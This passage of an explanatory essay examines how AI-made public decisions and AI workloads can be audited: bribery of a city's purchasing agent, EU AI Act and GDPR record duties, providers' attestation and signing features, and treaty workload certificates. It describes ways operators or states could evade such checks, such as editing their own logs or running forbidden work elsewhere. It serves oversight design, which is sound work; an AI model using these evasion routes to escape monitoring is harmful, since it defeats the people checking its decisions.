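The city could also wait five years before publishing everything. The official would then have to wait for his money, and at 8 percent interest a year, B would have to promise him about 73,000 to make the bribe worth 50,000 today. This makes bribery more expensive but doesn't prevent it, since the blockchain program can hold the money until then. The delay would also severely harm honest bidders. A would learn about a rigged sentence only after B's buses had been on the road for years, too late to win the contract.

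Random selection restricts the observer less. Ten officials each write and commit to a set of instructions, and the public beacon picks one set after the bidding deadline. A single bribe then has only a one in ten chance of affecting the tender, and B would have to corrupt six officials for a better than even chance. The city can publish the selected instructions at once, so A can check them in time to object. B still gets its receipt, but what the bribe buys is worth much less. The city has to pay for ten sets of instructions, and the draw may affect which honest bidder wins.

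Even when the details are hidden from the public, the operator normally has all the scores and random numbers. If it is B's accomplice, it can show B any of them. Some electronic voting systems divide the decryption key among several trustees so that none of them can open a vote alone. The city could likewise divide its keys among the procurement office, the auditor and a court, but then all three would have to cooperate before A could get an answer to a complaint.

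## Legal duties to keep records and what providers supply

City officials who give contracts to their friends are unlikely to volunteer a certificate, so the legal duty to keep records matters. The most detailed logging duty for AI is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

Annex III of the Act lists many of the uses that legally count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. It also covers public authorities' decisions about who qualifies for essential benefits, as Moghaddam (2026) points out in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*. Awarding public contracts is not on the list, so the city's purchasing agent probably needs no log under Article 12, even though it spends millions. An agent that decided housing benefit claims would need one.

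The log must help people notice when the system becomes dangerous or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider (the company that developed the system) monitor it after the sale, and help the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it runs. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

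Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. They must keep them for at least six months, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026). Article 26 of the EU AI Act, which Springlex reproduces, sets out the deployer's duty.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but six days before the start date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

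| System | Must comply by |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as deciding benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities, already in use before the relevant date and not significantly redesigned since | 2 August 2030 |

The last row matters most for corruption. A city that starts using its benefits agent in November 2027 can run it for almost three years before the logging duty applies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates don't depend on technical standards being ready, so a further general delay would need another change in the law.

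### How far the required log falls short of a certificate

| What a certificate needs | Nearest duty in the AI Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A complete record of inputs | Log events relevant to the three purposes | A duty to log every input |
| Evidence that nobody altered the log | None in Article 12 | Hashes, signatures or an outside witness |
| A procedure fixed in advance | Log events that help identify a substantial change | A commitment before the case begins |
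| A decision that others can repeat | None in Article 12 | Seeds, software versions and batch sizes |
| Access for outside observers | Access for public authorities | Access for the person or company that lost |

Providers have a lot of freedom over what to log. *Record-keeping*, an engineers' guide to the Act, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Even the detailed rule for face recognition leaves a gap that a briber could exploit. If a smuggler pays a technician to make the system ignore his face, the search finds no match, and the minimum log doesn't have to include his picture because it covers only input data that produced a match.

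Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be secure against tampering by unauthorised third parties. That duty doesn't stop the operator from editing its own log, which it is authorised to do, and Article 12 doesn't require the operator to send a hash of the log to anyone else first.

The Act also doesn't require records detailed enough to rerun a decision. An entry such as "claim 4417 refused, 10:42, version 3" might help a deployer notice that refusals had doubled since Monday, but an auditor couldn't use it to check whether version 3 refused the claim or an official typed in the refusal.

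National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. Article 74 lets them see a provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can also demand the source code if their other checks have failed and they need it to judge whether the system complies. The 2026 amendment strengthens the EU's AI Office, which supervises some systems directly. The Office's officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, and the Office can appoint outside auditors and order an operator to keep all relevant data.

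These powers can reveal more than a certificate, because an inspector who copies a company's records may find the payment itself. But an order to keep data can't bring back a log that the operator has already deleted. A claimant who suspects corruption can't use these powers herself, so she has to persuade an authority to investigate and then trust it.

An AI system's logs may also miss what the people around it did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, are not enough when people and AI systems decide together. Many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from supervision that nobody really exercised. For bribery, the important gap is the lack of a record of an official overruling the agent, or approving its output without reading it because somebody paid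 him to.

Moghaddam's design would record more. A language model drafts the argument for a decision, and fixed code admits it to the official record only if every claim either cites permitted evidence or is labelled as an assumption that a person must approve. The record links each part the AI wrote to the versions of the model and instructions, the documents retrieved and any human edits. This covers much of *x* and *f*, but a recorded version number does not prove that this version ran.

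### Duties outside the AI Act

Ordinary procurement law covers the bus tender better than the AI Act does. The EU's 2014 directive on public procurement requires authorities to keep enough documentation to justify their decisions at every stage, including records of communications with bidders and internal deliberations. They must keep it for at least three years after awarding the contract. A losing bidder can ask in writing for the characteristics and relative advantages of the winning bid, and the authority has 15 days to answer.

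A's director could use this right to learn that B won because of its repair plan. But the directive was written when people did the scoring, and a language model's reasons are weaker evidence than a person's. The city might send A the model's written reasoning in good faith, but that text doesn't show what produced the 38 points. The duty to document communications with bidders would still cover the salesman's message, whereas Article 12 doesn't guarantee a record of it even for high-risk systems.

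The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also gives people subject to an automated decision with serious effects the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this right to the case of a customer in Austria. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides what the customer may see.

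The words "actually applied" come close to the question of whether *f* really ran, but the ruling entitles the customer to an explanation, not to evidence that the explanation is true. A certificate could prove which model had run but wouldn't make the decision any easier to understand, so an explanation and a certificate would work best together.

### Deleting the data and keeping the hashes

The same privacy law lets an operator record only the personal data that a purpose requires, and keep it only for as long as the purpose requires. People can also ask for their data to be erased. But an auditor who wants to repeat the decision on a housing benefit claim needs everything in the claim, which may include bank statements, medical letters and the names of children.

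The conflict is mild at first, because the right to erasure doesn't cover files that the law obliges the city to keep or that it needs for a legal dispute. But if the city deletes a claimant's file after two years, as its rules require, and a former official confesses in the fourth year to taking bribes, the evidence that could show which decisions he influenced will be gone.

In a September 2026 survey of governance methods, Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests to an AI system is more like surveillance of communications than like financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws allow this monitoring in the detail that enforcement would need.

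Designers usually put only hashes in the permanent log and store the data elsewhere, so the operator can delete the data later. A Merkle tree still works after the deletion because its proofs need only the hash of each entry.

Like the bidders' prices, data that others could guess, such as a date of birth and an income, need a commitment instead of a bare hash. If the operator deletes the commitment's random number together with the file, nobody can test a guess against the commitment afterwards.

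The deletion also removes most of what made the certificate useful.

| Check | After the operator deletes the file |
|---|---|
| Did this entry exist on that date, unchanged since? | Still possible |
| Is a copy that someone else kept genuine? | Possible if the holder also kept the random number |
| Did the procedure give this output? | Not by running it again, but an earlier attestation or a suitable zero-knowledge proof still counts |
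| Did the file contain an offer of a bribe? | Impossible without another copy |
| Would the decision have been the same without the offer? | Impossible without another copy |

Once the file is gone, most of the remaining evidence shows only that the log is intact. The zero-knowledge proof in the third row must be one that observers can check using only the commitments, which rules out FlashProve's. No proof about the actual run can show what the procedure would have done with a different input, so the invariance test is no longer possible.

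The city could give each claimant a copy of her file and the random number on the day of the decision. An honest claimant could then challenge a refusal even years later. But a claimant who paid a bribe has good reason to get rid of her copy, so this helps people who were treated unfairly much more than it exposes those who were favored.

The tests could also be run before anything is deleted. A protected machine could search each file for offers, repeat the decision without any it found, and sign the results. The results could be kept for longer, since they need not contain personal details. This is probably the best compromise available, but it covers only the tests that somebody thought to run at the time. If investigators learn in the fourth year that the bribes took the form of a certain phrase in the covering letter, they can't search the deleted files for it.

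Encrypting the files and dividing the key among several offices preserves the evidence for any later question, but the files are still personal data as long as the offices together can read them. Destroying the key counts as deleting the files, and it prevents the same later checks.

Erasure is harder still when an agent has a memory. Suppose the agent saved a note about one claimant and consulted that note when deciding another's case. If the first claimant has her data erased, an auditor can no longer repeat the decision about the second. Keeping each case's memory separate avoids this and stops an old favour from influencing a new case.

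### What four large providers offer

Even a city that wants to issue certificates depends on what it can buy. Ansari examined twenty methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems in use, and looked for them in the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari relied on the companies' own documentation, saved on 22 May 2026, and covered Amazon's in less detail.

Ansari gave each method one of four ratings. "Currently deployable" means at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in production. "Near-term" means the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration. "Requires R&D" means important parts are missing and may take five to ten years. "Speculative" means the method exists only as an idea. Ansari chose the less favourable rating when in doubt. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty methods and agreed with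 Ansari on five.

| Method | Rating | What the four providers offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Near-term | Protected machines for rent, but no attestation with the answers of their model services |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | Nothing |
| Certificate for each output | Requires R&D | Nothing |
| Signed tool calls | Currently deployable | Signatures from Anthropic and Google |

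None of the four providers issued a full certificate for each output. Ansari defines this as a certificate that ties the output to its input, the model's weights and the configuration of the protected hardware. That definition is close to the format Duddu and colleagues proposed. The obstacle to attestation was mainly commercial. Google and Amazon already rented out protected machines, and NVIDIA's chips supported the feature, but no provider had connected it to the service customers use to access its models.

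The top rating for signed tool calls is easy to misread, because the signatures that providers supply protect the provider against customers who alter a conversation. Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning so that when a customer's program sends a block back, Anthropic's servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. Google does something similar for reasoning and tool calls, and its Gemini 3 Pro model rejects a request if a required signature is missing. A stronger version, which would let a third party such as A's auditor verify where a tool call came from, was not on offer. The second rater placed signed tool calls one step lower.

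The providers' own logs are a poor substitute. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. These periods are all shorter than the AI Act's six months, so a city that must comply has to store its own logs. Google can save requests and responses to a database for some models, but the database belongs to the customer. In the tender, the customer is the city, which observers don't want to have to trust.

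Ansari's estimate of five to ten years for zero-knowledge proofs now looks too long. FlashProve and Sable appeared two months after the paper, although FlashProve is a prototype for short texts. Ansari also concludes that a government can't yet usefully require a certificate for each output, because no product exists that would let anyone comply, and this still seems right. A large buyer could change that, since attested answers depend more on integrating existing technology than on inventing something new.

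In the survey, Ansari also rated how well each method would stop developers, deployers, users and people who retrain a model, each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the twenty methods were adequate against users of low capability. Against deployers, who correspond to the operator of a decision certificate, only 11 of the 60 ratings were "adequate", nine of them for deployers of low capability. A decision certificate has to protect the public from deployers, who are the providers' customers, but the industry has built its controls mostly to protect providers from them.

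Seventeen of the twenty methods were inadequate against a state that deploys the system itself. The other three, which were attested inference, signed tool calls and rate limits, offered only partial protection. Most of the methods depend on a cooperative platform, but a state can run the model on its own machines. It may also be able to compromise the keys behind signatures and attestations.

Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs inadequate because nobody sold them, not because a state could forge them. A government can't make a valid proof of a false computation just by owning the computer. But it could prove an innocent computation while running a forbidden one elsewhere, and any treaty would have to solve that problem.

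### Workload certificates between states

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how two rival states could each check that the other complies with an agreement on AI. Such an agreement might bar anyone from deploying a powerful new model widely until tests show that it doesn't make weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain. The study draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, and considers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

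They divide the task into four questions. Were the declared models and outputs produced as the state claims? Do the declared models have the required properties, such as acceptable test results? Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did? Are there any hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

A workload certificate is a hardware-backed record of the work a chip has done. It could help answer the first three questions.

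1. The state declares a model and commits to its weights.
2. Both sides' approved software tests that model on protected machines and reports only the results.
3. Chips in the data centres log which code and which model they run, and sign the logs.
4. The inspectors' software compares the logs with the declaration, without showing the weights to the inspectors.
5. The inspectors add up the chip time in the certificates and compare it with the total available.

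A data centre with 10,000 chips can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the certificates and recorded idle time account for 6.9 million, the other 300,000 could have kept about 417 chips running undeclared work all month. Power meters and other sensors can provide a separate estimate of how heavily the chips were used, in case the state switched off logging on some of them.

Treaties require more of certificates than any other use. The city only has to show that one award came from one procedure, whatever else the same model does on other machines, but a state has to show that nothing forbidden ran anywhere. Certificates for permitted work can't establish that on their own. The fourth question can't be answered with certificates at all, because a hidden data centre won't issue any.

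The opponent is also far stronger. Baker and colleagues ask for methods that work against states determined to conceal violations, and such a state may control the chip factory as well as the data centre. They list research problems that include scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design, so that inspectors can find hidden circuits. They also list developing thoroughly vetted, open hardware designs for the security features and getting them into the leading chips. States may have to replace chips already installed. A bus company bidding for a contract would not need to worry about any of this.

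Secrecy also makes checking harder. A city can let an auditor bound to secrecy rerun its decision, but neither state will hand its best model to a rival's inspectors. The two states would need small computer clusters that both can guard and inspect, where inspectors could rerun samples of the model's work without taking anything away.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose supplementing certificates with other checks, in six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A full version of each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeats one still has to defeat the others. The security features in the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But Baker and colleagues expect that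 states could get around all three technical layers (the chip features, taps and sensors) until research has made substantial progress.

The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't require new technology, and intelligence agencies already exist. But nobody knows how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people took part in a violation and how loyal they are.
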